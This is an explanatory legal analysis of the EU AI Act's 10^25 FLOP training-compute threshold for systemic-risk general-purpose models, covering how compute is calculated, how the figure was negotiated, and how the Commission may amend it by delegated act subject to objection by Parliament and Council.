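# Revising the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act

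## What the 10^25 FLOP threshold does and where it came from

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it regulates AI systems according to the risk of their uses, but its fifth chapter covers the large models on which many of those systems run. Article 51 singles out the most capable models for extra duties, partly by the amount of computation used to train them. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission, the EU's executive, is responsible for changing this threshold as the technology advances. It would do so by delegated act, a binding measure that amends non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. People disagree about how the Commission should use this power. Some want to raise the threshold, either once or by a standing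 rule. Others want to keep or lower it, and others want to supplement or replace it with different measures.

### FLOP and training compute

A floating-point number is stored in a computer's version of scientific notation, as a whole number of fixed length multiplied by a power of a fixed base. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s is the number of steps per second, and people writing about the Act sometimes confuse the two.) To train a model, developers feed it data and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes.

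A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips would need about a month. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of this size at tens of millions of euros, based on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

Developers can work out the total in two ways, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, call the hardware-based and the parameter-based approach. On the hardware side, they multiply the speed at which their chips actually ran by the time those chips spent on training. The parameter-based approach needs only two facts about the model and a common rule of thumb:

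C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 means that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4.

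Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, in July 2024 after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. By the same formula, the model crossed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the run. Developers choose the model size and the quantity of data, so they can do this calculation before training starts. This matters legally because the two weeks that a provider has to notify the Commission can start once it becomes known that a model will pass the threshold.

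The formula describes one main training run of a model that uses all its parameters on every token. If a model uses only some of them, N is the number in use. The legislators defined the total more broadly in recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles and guide their interpretation. They included all computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues still found the Act's phrase "cumulative amount of computation" hard to apply. They recommended counting by default everything that contributes directly to the deployed model's parameters, and allowing exclusions only on stated criteria.

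### The capability test, designation and the presumption

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems. In 2023, the European Commission gave GPT-4 as an example of such a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system that contains one. The Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* puts the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, a figure from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Providers of all general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

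The extra duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain and have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples in 2023 included serious accidents, far-reaching cyberattacks, and harmful biases that spread from one model to many applications.

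Article 51(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". It also qualifies if the Commission designates it by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the number of users and the model's level of autonomy.

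Article 51(2) introduces the 10^25 FLOP figure as a rule of evidence for the capability test. The Commission does not have to show that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, because the law presumes it does. A model below the threshold can still fall into the class if it meets the capability test on other evidence or if the Commission designates it.

Classification obliges a provider to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. A provider may contest the classification by arguing that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such arguments should focus on the model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models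 in the AI Act* (2024) compares this right to large platforms' right under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for "gatekeepers", and suggests that legislators may have included the right because so little was known about the systemic risks of highly capable models.

Compute has several advantages as a stand-in for capability. Developers can estimate it in advance, whereas they may understand the full range of a model's capabilities only after release. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders such as cloud companies could check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that a threshold in FLOP concentrates regulation on the companies with the most money to spend. Research on scaling laws, the regular relations between training resources and performance, links compute to capability. Erben and colleagues consider that link imperfect but the best available before deployment.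 The legislators were also cautious, calling training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" in recital 111 and tying that judgement to the state of the art when the Act entered into force.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models of the day, so the standard rises whenever someone builds a better one. The 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, and much of the later dispute comes from this mismatch.

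### How the number entered the Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its negotiating position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. The European Parliament followed in June 2023 with duties for what it called foundation models. According to Kutterer, compute thresholds came up late. The figures debated in the trilogue, the three-way negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 100,000. Kutterer traces the idea to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and to a July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a level at which any foundation model might show "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

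The threshold was still 10^26 on 28 November 2023, when Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, sent member states' representatives a draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). That draft also presumed that a model had a significant impact on the market if it was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. By 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had cut the compute figure to 10^25, added the word "cumulative" before the amount of compute, and removed the presumption about business users. It had also switched the Commission's power to update the threshold from implementing acts to delegated acts, although the Presidency preferred implementing acts because they involve member states more closely.

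Neither draft contains a reason for the tenfold cut. It may be connected with the loss of the business-user presumption. Without that separate test for widely used models, classification depended more on the compute threshold, which at 10^26 might have covered no model then on the market. This is conjecture, and the law still takes reach into account. Reach is part of the definition of systemic risk, and according to Kutterer, the figure of 10,000 business users is among the factors the Commission may consider when it designates a model.

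The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December 2023. Three days later, the European Commission wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers, that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". Commission officials were more guarded with journalists. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, they said the threshold could roughly capture the frontier, declined to confirm that either model exceeded it, and left providers to calculate their own training compute. OpenAI and Google had not published those figures for the two models, which probably explains why the Commission wrote "likely" and why its officials were guarded.

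On this evidence, the negotiators set the threshold to fall just below the leading models of late 2023. The Commission argued that extra duties for providers of models above it were reasonable because the capabilities of those models were "not yet well enough understood". It did not claim to have found that danger begins at 10^25 FLOP. Kutterer was unsure at the time how "high-impact capabilities" related to the "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" of the July 2023 paper, and where the lower threshold fitted in. A threshold chosen for the models it would catch becomes harder to defend within a few years, and the people who chose this one seem to have known that. At the press briefing, officials called it an initial threshold. In the questions and answers, the Commission called FLOP "a first proxy" and foresaw that the figure could go up or down as methods of measuring capability improved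 and as the compute needed for a given performance changed. In recital 111, the legislators then also called the threshold "initial" and wrote that it should be adjusted over time for algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, and supplemented with benchmarks and indicators.

### The number and its enforcement in 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. On 23 November 2026, the European Commission's site showed that figure in Article 51, in a version of the Act consolidated as at 27 July 2026. Parliament and Council had by then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that addressed implementation problems and postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to an updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's site marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Article 51 is not marked. In May 2026, however,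 the Commission noted on its fact page on general-purpose models that the threshold was "currently under review".

The outcome of that review has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties that providers of systemic-risk models have had since 2 August 2025. Its AI Office, the department that supervises general-purpose models, can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

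The AI Office has presented the change as modest. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. The Office nevertheless used one of those powers within weeks. On 24 August 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which sets out most of the extra obligations.

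## What the Commission may change by delegated act

The Commission can change only what Parliament and the Council have authorised it to change. Under Article 51(3), it "shall adopt delegated acts" to "amend the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". It is to do so in light of technological developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

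No EU court appears to have interpreted this sentence, so its limits must be inferred from its wording, the EU treaties and judgments about similar powers. On that basis, the Commission could almost certainly raise the number to 10^26, but almost certainly could not abolish the compute test. It is less clear whether it could replace the number with a formula or let a benchmark score trigger the presumption.

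### The thresholds and the grounds for changing them

Article 51's only numerical threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in paragraph 2. Paragraph 1 contains only the capability test and the Commission's power to designate models, so it is not obvious what amending its "thresholds" could mean. The draft of 28 November 2023 had two numerical presumptions, one for compute and one for business users. The phrase may remain because the negotiators removed the second presumption without updating the references to it. That is a guess, and courts prefer to give every word of a law some effect.

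Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, reads Article 51(3) literally and concludes that the Commission can amend both the high-impact capabilities and the FLOP threshold. On this view the capability test is itself a threshold, because a model either reaches the required level or does not. But Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97* page, which lists every provision under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts, does not include Article 3. The Commission therefore could not use Article 51(3) to redefine the term, for example by setting a fixed level of ability instead of comparing models with the most advanced ones. It could probably set numerical criteria for establishing that a model matches the most advanced ones. This narrower reading gives the reference to paragraph 1 some meaning without changing the definition.

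The legislators' two examples of technological developments support opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it. In 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described both pressures to the legal news service Out-Law, saying that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*).

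The Commission may raise or lower the threshold, but not for any reason it chooses. Out-Law pointed out that a higher threshold would suit the Commission's promise to cut red tape. The Commission may well have that motive, but if it justified the change only by the burden on companies, a challenger could object that Article 51(3) mentions only technological grounds.

### Whether the Commission must act

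Out-Law calls Article 51(3) a "statutory duty" to update the thresholds. Whether it is one has some practical importance because experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026 and the Commission had not committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). If there is a duty, someone could in principle enforce it through an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The applicant must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission does not define its position within two months, the applicant has two more months to bring the case.

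Sweden won such a case in 2015. A regulation on biocidal products, such as disinfectants and pesticides, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, arguing that its proposed criteria had met scientific criticism and that it needed to carry out an impact analysis. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, rejected both arguments because the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" (General Court of the European Union, *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria*, 2015).

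Parliament lost a similar case eight years later. Under the EU's visa rules, if a country still required visas from some EU citizens after 24 months, the Commission "shall adopt" a delegated act suspending visa-free travel for that country's nationals. The United States still required visas from Bulgarians, Croatians, Cypriots and Romanians. The Court of Justice accepted in *Parliament v Commission* (2023) that the wording alone suggested an obligation, but found that the Commission had a choice. The same article required the Commission to consider the results of diplomacy and the consequences for foreign relations, which would have been pointless if suspension were automatic.

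Article 51(3) resembles the visa rule more than the biocides rule because it has no deadline and the words "when necessary" require a judgement. The legislators imposed a firmer duty elsewhere. In the text of the Digital Omnibus published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a new paragraph on high-risk systems begins, "By 2 August 2027, the Commission shall adopt delegated acts", but they added no such date to Article 51(3).

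Even so, "shall" probably has some force. In Article 52(4), on the criteria for designation, the legislators wrote only that the Commission "is empowered" to adopt delegated acts. The difference suggests that under Article 51(3) the Commission must act once it concludes that a change is necessary, and that it cannot ignore the question. It may also have less room for political judgement than in the visa case. In that case the Commission could cite foreign relations because the legislators had told it to consider them, but under Article 51(3) it would have to defend inaction on the basis of technology and the state of the art. An applicant could quote Regnier's remarks as evidence that the threshold was out of date, although Regnier described developments the Commission was still assessing and did not say a change had become necessary.

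The Commission might not avoid a lawsuit by replying that the threshold is under review. In the biocides case it told Sweden that preparatory work was continuing, and the General Court held that this did not amount to defining a position. In the visa case the Commission gave Parliament detailed reasons for refusing to act, but the Court of Justice still admitted the action, because otherwise an institution could prolong its inaction by explaining it. The Court limited this reasoning to disputes between institutions. An AI company or a campaign group would find it harder to sue, because a reasoned refusal can end the case for other applicants.

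Even if an applicant successfully challenged the Commission's failure to act, the Commission would still choose the threshold. *The Commission was not required to suspend the exemption* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary of the visa judgment, explains that an institution whose inaction is unlawful must end it "by appropriate measures".

### Essential and non-essential elements

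The treaties set a further limit that the legislators cannot waive. *Article 290* TFEU (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) allows them to delegate to the Commission the power "to supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of a law. The essential elements of an area must stay in the law, and the legislators must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. The power under Article 51(3) of the AI Act lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council opposes this.

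The treaty contains no test for which elements of a law are essential, but a numerical limit can be one. In the Euro 6 standard, the legislators limited cars' nitrogen oxide emissions to 80 milligrams per kilometre. In 2016 the Commission set the limit for road tests of new cars at 168 milligrams at first and 120 later, citing statistical and technical uncertainty. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. The General Court of the European Union found that the Euro 6 limits were an essential element of the law and that the Commission had no power to amend them (*The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018).

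The General Court's judgment seems to count against multiplying the AI Act's threshold by ten, but it is weak authority for two reasons. First, the Court of Justice set it aside in January 2022, including its ruling on essential elements, because the cities were not directly concerned by the measure and so could not bring the case (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). Second, the Commission was relying on a power over test procedures in that case, whereas the legislators expressly included the threshold in Article 51(3).

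A more recent judgment favours the Commission. In September 2025, the General Court rejected Austria's argument that the Commission could not classify nuclear energy as a sustainable investment by delegated act because a matter so political and controversial had to be essential. According to the law firm Linklaters' article *EU General Court upholds Commission's classification of nuclear energy and natural gas*, the judges looked at what the legislators had decided. The law was neutral between technologies and expressly excluded only power generation from solid fossil fuels, so the choice about nuclear energy remained open. The judges also gave the Commission wide discretion on complex technical questions. Austria could still appeal when the court issued the judgment.

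This approach suggests separating the choices that Parliament and Council settled in the AI Act from those they left open. They decided that the most capable general-purpose models should carry extra duties, that training compute should create a presumption that a model belongs to this group, and that providers could contest that presumption. Those choices look essential, or close to it, but the compute level that triggers the presumption does not, because legislators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26, called the result "initial" and expected adjustments.

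### Amending and supplementing

Article 51(3) empowers the Commission to "amend" the thresholds and to "supplement" the benchmarks and indicators. The choice of verb can decide whether a delegated act is valid. The leading case, C-286/14, concerned the Connecting Europe Facility, an EU fund for transport, energy and digital networks. Parliament and Council had authorised the Commission to adopt delegated acts "detailing" the transport funding priorities, and the Commission did so by adding material to an annex of the law. Parliament objected that the power to add detail did not include the power to alter the law's text.

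The Court of Justice agreed in March 2016. It held that Article 290 recognises only two kinds of power, to amend and to supplement, and that the Commission may not choose between them when the legislators have not. A power to amend allows the Commission to modify or repeal non-essential elements of a law, so the Commission need not comply with the element it is changing. A power to supplement allows it only to work out details that the legislators left unspecified, and it must comply with the rest of the law and put the result in a separate act. The Court annulled the Commission's measure, and the Commission replaced it with a separate act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1649* (2016).

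The European Commission's *Implementation of Article 290 of the Treaty* (2009) suggested that a measure could count as supplementing a legislative act if it added new non-essential rules "which change the framework of the legislative act". After the 2016 judgment, relying on this broader reading of "supplement" to add benchmarks to Article 51 would be risky.

The case law also helps to explain why the negotiators of the AI Act moved from implementing acts to delegated acts in December 2023. The Commission uses implementing acts to apply a law uniformly, and committees of member states supervise their use. The Court of Justice held in 2014 that the Commission cannot use them to amend a law. Since the threshold was in the Act itself, an implementing act would probably have been the wrong instrument for changing it.

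### The separate power over Annex XIII

Article 52(4) gives the Commission a power, separate from its power over the threshold, to amend Annex XIII "by specifying and updating the criteria" in it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 52*). These designation criteria include training compute, which the Commission may also estimate from the cost, duration or energy consumption of training (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). Carey finds it unclear whether the Commission must apply all the criteria or may select among them, and how it should weigh them.

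The Commission could use this power to answer Carey's questions. For example, it could state how much weight to give to performance on particular tests, or update the criterion on training compute to account for new training methods. Because the legislators chose the word "amend", the Commission could write such changes into the annex. It is less certain whether the Commission could add a wholly new criterion, because the power covers the criteria "set out in that Annex". Where an addition is closely related to an existing criterion, the Commission could reduce this uncertainty by presenting it as a specification of that criterion.

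The Commission could amend Annex XIII to make it easier to designate capable models that fall below 10^25 FLOP. For each model, it would still have to justify a separate decision based on an overall assessment, and the provider could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons. Amending the annex cannot alter the presumption in Article 51(2), which would still apply to models above 10^25 FLOP.

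### Raising the number to 10^26

Replacing 10^25 with 10^26 in Article 51(2) would be the simplest use of the power. The legislators named the threshold, chose the verb "amend" and expected adjustments. If the Commission explained the increase by citing developments in technology, a court would probably review its technical judgement lightly, as the General Court did in the Austrian case.

After the change, the presumption would no longer cover Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would need other evidence to keep it classified as a systemic-risk model.

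The Commission could lower the threshold on the same legal basis, but a large enough change in either direction would be open to challenge as altering an essential element of the Act. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission's guidelines begin to treat language models as general-purpose, would extend the presumption of systemic risk to almost all general-purpose models and erase the distinction between the Act's two tiers. A threshold of 10^30 FLOP, far above any known training run, would leave the presumption applying to no model. A tenfold change is well short of both extremes, particularly since the negotiators themselves had considered 10^26.

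### Replacing the number with a formula

Suppose the Commission amended Article 51(2) so that the threshold was always one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 would be above it. If another company then completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the same model would drop below it, without any new decision by the Commission.

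There is a reasonable argument that the Commission could lawfully replace the fixed threshold with a formula. The legislators authorised it to amend "thresholds", and a threshold need not be a fixed number. The Act already defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a moving threshold might reflect the state of the art better than a fixed one. Parliament and Council could also object to the formula before it took effect.

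The procedure in Article 97 suggests that the Commission may not replace the threshold with a formula. Before each delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and afterwards it must notify Parliament and Council, either of which can block the act. They could object to a formula only once, before anyone knew what thresholds it would produce. If they later revoked the Commission's power, the formula would still apply, because revocation does not affect delegated acts already in force. The words "when necessary" also suggest that the Commission should decide whether each change is needed.

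A provider could not reliably meet the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission if the threshold depended on a competitor's unpublished training compute. The Commission could solve this by announcing the largest run's compute each year, but if it had to estimate that figure, it would be setting the threshold itself through a notice that Parliament and the Council could not block.

A formula is therefore legally doubtful, and more so the more judgement it takes to apply. A timetable would be legally safer. The Commission could adopt one delegated act that sets a threshold of, say, 3 × 10^25 FLOP from 2028 and 10^26 from 2030. Everyone would know the numbers in advance, and Parliament and Council could object to them. The Commission would still have to explain why it could predict the state of the art that far ahead.

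### Adding a benchmark score

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models. The Commission clearly has some power over them, since Article 51(3) mentions them, but their legal effect is uncertain.

The Commission would have a strong legal basis for adopting a separate delegated act on how to apply the capability test. The act could list benchmarks, prescribe how to run them and state which scores indicate that a model matches the most advanced ones. Article 51(1) requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" without naming any, so the act would fill in a detail that the legislators left unspecified. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could then qualify on its benchmark results, although no presumption would apply to it.

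It would be riskier to add a second presumption to Article 51(2), so that a model exceeding either 10^25 FLOP or a given benchmark score was presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission may amend the thresholds already listed there, but a benchmark score is not one of them. It may only supplement benchmarks, and under the 2016 judgment a power to supplement does not include changing the text. A defender of the change could rely on Carey's wider reading and argue that the score merely puts a number on the threshold in paragraph 1. That might succeed, but the defender would still have to explain why the Commission could attach a presumption to the score when the legislators attached one only to compute.

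A score that narrowed the presumption would be even harder to defend. If a model had to exceed 10^25 FLOP and also reach a certain score, some models that the legislators presumed to have high-impact capabilities would escape the presumption. A supplementing act cannot contradict the law it supplements, so the Commission would need to present the combined test as an amended compute threshold, which is a strained reading of that term.

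### Removing the compute test

The best argument for removing the threshold by delegated act comes from the Connecting Europe Facility judgment, in which the Court of Justice described amendment as a power to modify or repeal. If the Commission repealed Article 51(2), the capability test and the power to designate models would remain, so there would still be a class of systemic-risk models.

The wording of the power probably does not allow the Commission to repeal the threshold. The Commission may amend thresholds so that they "reflect the state of the art", which assumes that a threshold remains. Recital 111 likewise refers to adjusting and supplementing the threshold, not to abandoning it. Repeal would also remove the presumption and undo the legislators' decision about who must produce evidence first. The same objection applies to replacing training compute with another measure, such as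 a company's spending on research or a model's number of users.

Such changes almost certainly require ordinary legislation, in which the Commission makes a proposal and Parliament and the Council adopt it with any amendments they agree on. This procedure lets them alter essential elements, redefine high-impact capabilities or give the Commission a broader power. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) followed this route under Article 114 TFEU, the legal basis for harmonising rules in the EU's internal market.

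### What guidelines can change

In its non-binding guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission explains how it understands the Act and intends to apply it. It cannot use them to replace 10^25 with another number, and it does not have to submit them to Parliament and the Council for possible objection.

Guidelines can still affect which models cross the threshold, because the total depends on which computation developers count. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies only if the synthetic data generation counts. The Commission has some freedom to settle such questions where the Act is unclear, but less where the legislators have given their view, and recital 111 includes synthetic data generation. If the Commission excluded such computation altogether to spare models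 near the threshold, it would be trying to achieve the effect of an amendment without following the amendment procedure, and a court could reject its interpretation.

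## How Parliament and Council can stop a change

When the Commission adopts a delegated act on the threshold, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If either objects, the act never takes effect. Neither can amend the act, and objecting requires an unusually large majority of 361 of Parliament's 720 members, or at least 20 of the 27 governments in the Council. Each can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. These rules are in Article 97, which applies to all delegated acts under the AI Act.

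### Consultation before adoption

When the Commission consults the national experts, whom each member state chooses, it must follow the *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (Council of the EU, 2016), which Parliament, Council and Commission concluded on 13 April 2016. The Commission must send the experts its draft in time for them to prepare. After the discussion, it must tell them its conclusions and how it will take their views into account. If it later changes the content of the draft, it must let them react to the new version. For example, if the experts discussed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the Commission then settled on 5 × 10^25, it would have to ask for their reactions to the new figure, although it could do so in writing.

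Parliament and Council receive the drafts at the same time as the national experts and may send their own experts to the meetings. This is their best chance to influence the threshold, because the Commission can still rewrite the text at that stage.

The Commission also committed in the agreement to hold public consultations on delegated acts. The agreement sets no minimum length, but the Commission normally publishes a draft on its website for four weeks and invites comments. If it expects an act to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, it must also carry out an impact assessment. The Commission could argue either way about whether a new threshold would have such effects, since it would directly affect only a few companies but would decide which of their models are subject to the Act's heaviest duties.

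The national experts cannot veto a delegated act. In *Application of Articles 290 (delegated acts) and 291 (implementing acts) TFEU* (2011), the Council's Legal Service advised that the treaty permits only two controls over delegated acts, objection and revocation, so the outcome of a consultation cannot bind the Commission. The Legal Service also doubted that legislators could make consultation compulsory, but in 2016 Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on a standard clause requiring it, which Article 97 contains. A court might annul the act on procedural grounds if the Commission skipped the consultation, but the Commission could consult the experts, reject their advice and still meet the requirement.

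### From notification to entry into force

As soon as the Commission adopts the act, it must notify Parliament and Council at the same time. Under the 2016 agreement, the objection period starts once both have received the act in all the EU's official languages. The Commission may publish the act in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, only after that period ends or both institutions have said they will not object.

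The three-month objection period is longer than the agreement's norm of two months, which can be extended by two more. The legislators also left out the urgency procedure found in some other EU laws, which allows a delegated act to apply immediately and obliges the Commission to repeal it if either institution objects. The Commission therefore could not lower the threshold immediately after an unexpected technical advance. In the meantime, it would have to rely on the capability test or designate individual models.

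Suppose the Commission notified both institutions of a new threshold on 1 March 2027, in all languages, and neither objected to the act nor cleared it early. Under Article 297 TFEU, a regulation enters into force on the date stated in it or, if it has none, on the twentieth day after publication. If the Commission published the act on the first possible day, the dates would be as follows.

| Step | Without extension | With extension |
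|---|---|---|
| Notification | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Objection period ends | 1 June 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| Earliest publication | 2 June 2027 | 2 September 2027 |
| Entry into force, if set for the day after publication | 3 June 2027 | 3 September 2027 |
| Entry into force, if the act states no date | 22 June 2027 | 22 September 2027 |

Without early clearance, the act could take effect on 2 June at the earliest, or 2 September with the extension, assuming it took effect on the day of publication. If both institutions told the Commission in mid-April that they would not object, the Commission could publish the act then and save about six weeks.

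The whole process would take longer than the table suggests, because the Commission would have to consult the experts and the public before 1 March. Holidays can add to the delay. To protect the time for scrutiny, the Commission does not normally send delegated acts to Parliament and Council between 15 July and 20 August or between 22 December and 6 January. An act ready in mid-July 2027 would reach them in late August, and the objection period would end in late November, or in late February 2028 with an extension.

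### The majorities

Under Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), Parliament needs a majority of its component members to object or revoke, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Parliament has 720 members, so it needs 361 votes however many take part, and members who abstain or stay away therefore help the Commission. If 600 voted, opponents of the act would need just over 60 per cent of them.

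In the Council, a qualified majority usually means 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Article 238(2) of the same treaty raises the required share of states to 72 per cent when the Council "does not act on a proposal from the Commission". The Council's *Qualified majority* page gives this as at least 20 of 27 states, still with 65 per cent of the population.

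The higher figure, 72 per cent, almost certainly applies to objections, because the Commission has already adopted the delegated act by the time the Council votes, so it is no longer a proposal. Linklaters applied the 72 per cent rule when it explained how the Council could veto a delegated act on sustainable investment. The Council's own practice is consistent with this but does not prove it. In July 2019, 21 of the EU's then 28 governments opposed a delegated act on connected vehicles, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act* (2019). Because 72 per cent of 28 is 20.16, 21 was the smallest number that would have met the higher requirement, but it would also have met the lower one.

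Abstentions count against an objection in the Council too. Eight governments can therefore block an objection by voting against it or abstaining, as can a smaller group that represents more than 35 per cent of the EU's population.

In December 2023, the negotiators switched from implementing acts to delegated acts. Under the stricter of the two procedures for implementing acts, a committee of national experts can block a measure with the ordinary majority of 55 per cent of states, according to the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts* page. Parliament and Council cannot block it. If that procedure had applied to the threshold, 15 governments could have stopped a change through their experts. Under the delegated-act procedure, it takes 20 governments to stop a change, but Parliament can also do so on its own.

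### Rejecting without amending

Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act but cannot amend it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and most members of Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, Parliament could only accept 10^26 or object and keep 10^25. The Council would face the same choice. If the Legal Service was right that the treaty permits only objection and revocation, the legislators could not have given themselves a power to amend delegated acts.

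The Commission thus has considerable freedom over the size of a change. It needs only a threshold that neither 361 members of Parliament nor 20 governments would reject in favour of the present one, even if Parliament and Council would prefer another. A successful objection keeps the present threshold, so objecting helps opponents of any increase more than people who want a different increase. The power to object does not help someone who wants the Commission to lower the threshold, because there is nothing to object to until the Commission acts.

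Parliament and Council come closest to being able to make a partial objection when the Commission uses several powers in one act. The 2016 agreement allows this if the powers are closely linked in substance, and an objecting institution should say which of them its objection concerns. If the Commission combined a higher threshold under Article 51(3) with new designation criteria under Article 52(4), Parliament could object to the threshold alone. The agreement does not specify whether the rest of the act would then enter into force. Parliament still could not set a different threshold itself.

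In practice, Parliament and Council can bargain before the Commission adopts an act. If enough members or governments make clear during the consultation that they would reject a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the Commission has a reason to choose a lower one. After adoption, Parliament and Council can reject the act and explain their reasons. The Commission can then try again with a new act, but this restarts the consultation and the objection period.

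### Revocation and renewal

Parliament or Council can revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold at any time, even before the Commission has used it. Parliament needs a majority of its members and Council a qualified majority. Either can revoke the power in Article 51(3) and leave the Commission's other delegated powers under the Act in place. An institution that starts a procedure that could lead to revocation must inform the other two at least a month before it decides. The decision takes effect the day after it is published, or on a later date that it specifies.

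Revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force. If the threshold had been raised to 10^26 a year earlier, Parliament could use revocation to prevent further changes but not to undo the increase. Article 97 does not expressly cover an act still in its objection period, but this hardly matters, because a majority large enough to revoke the power could object to the act instead.

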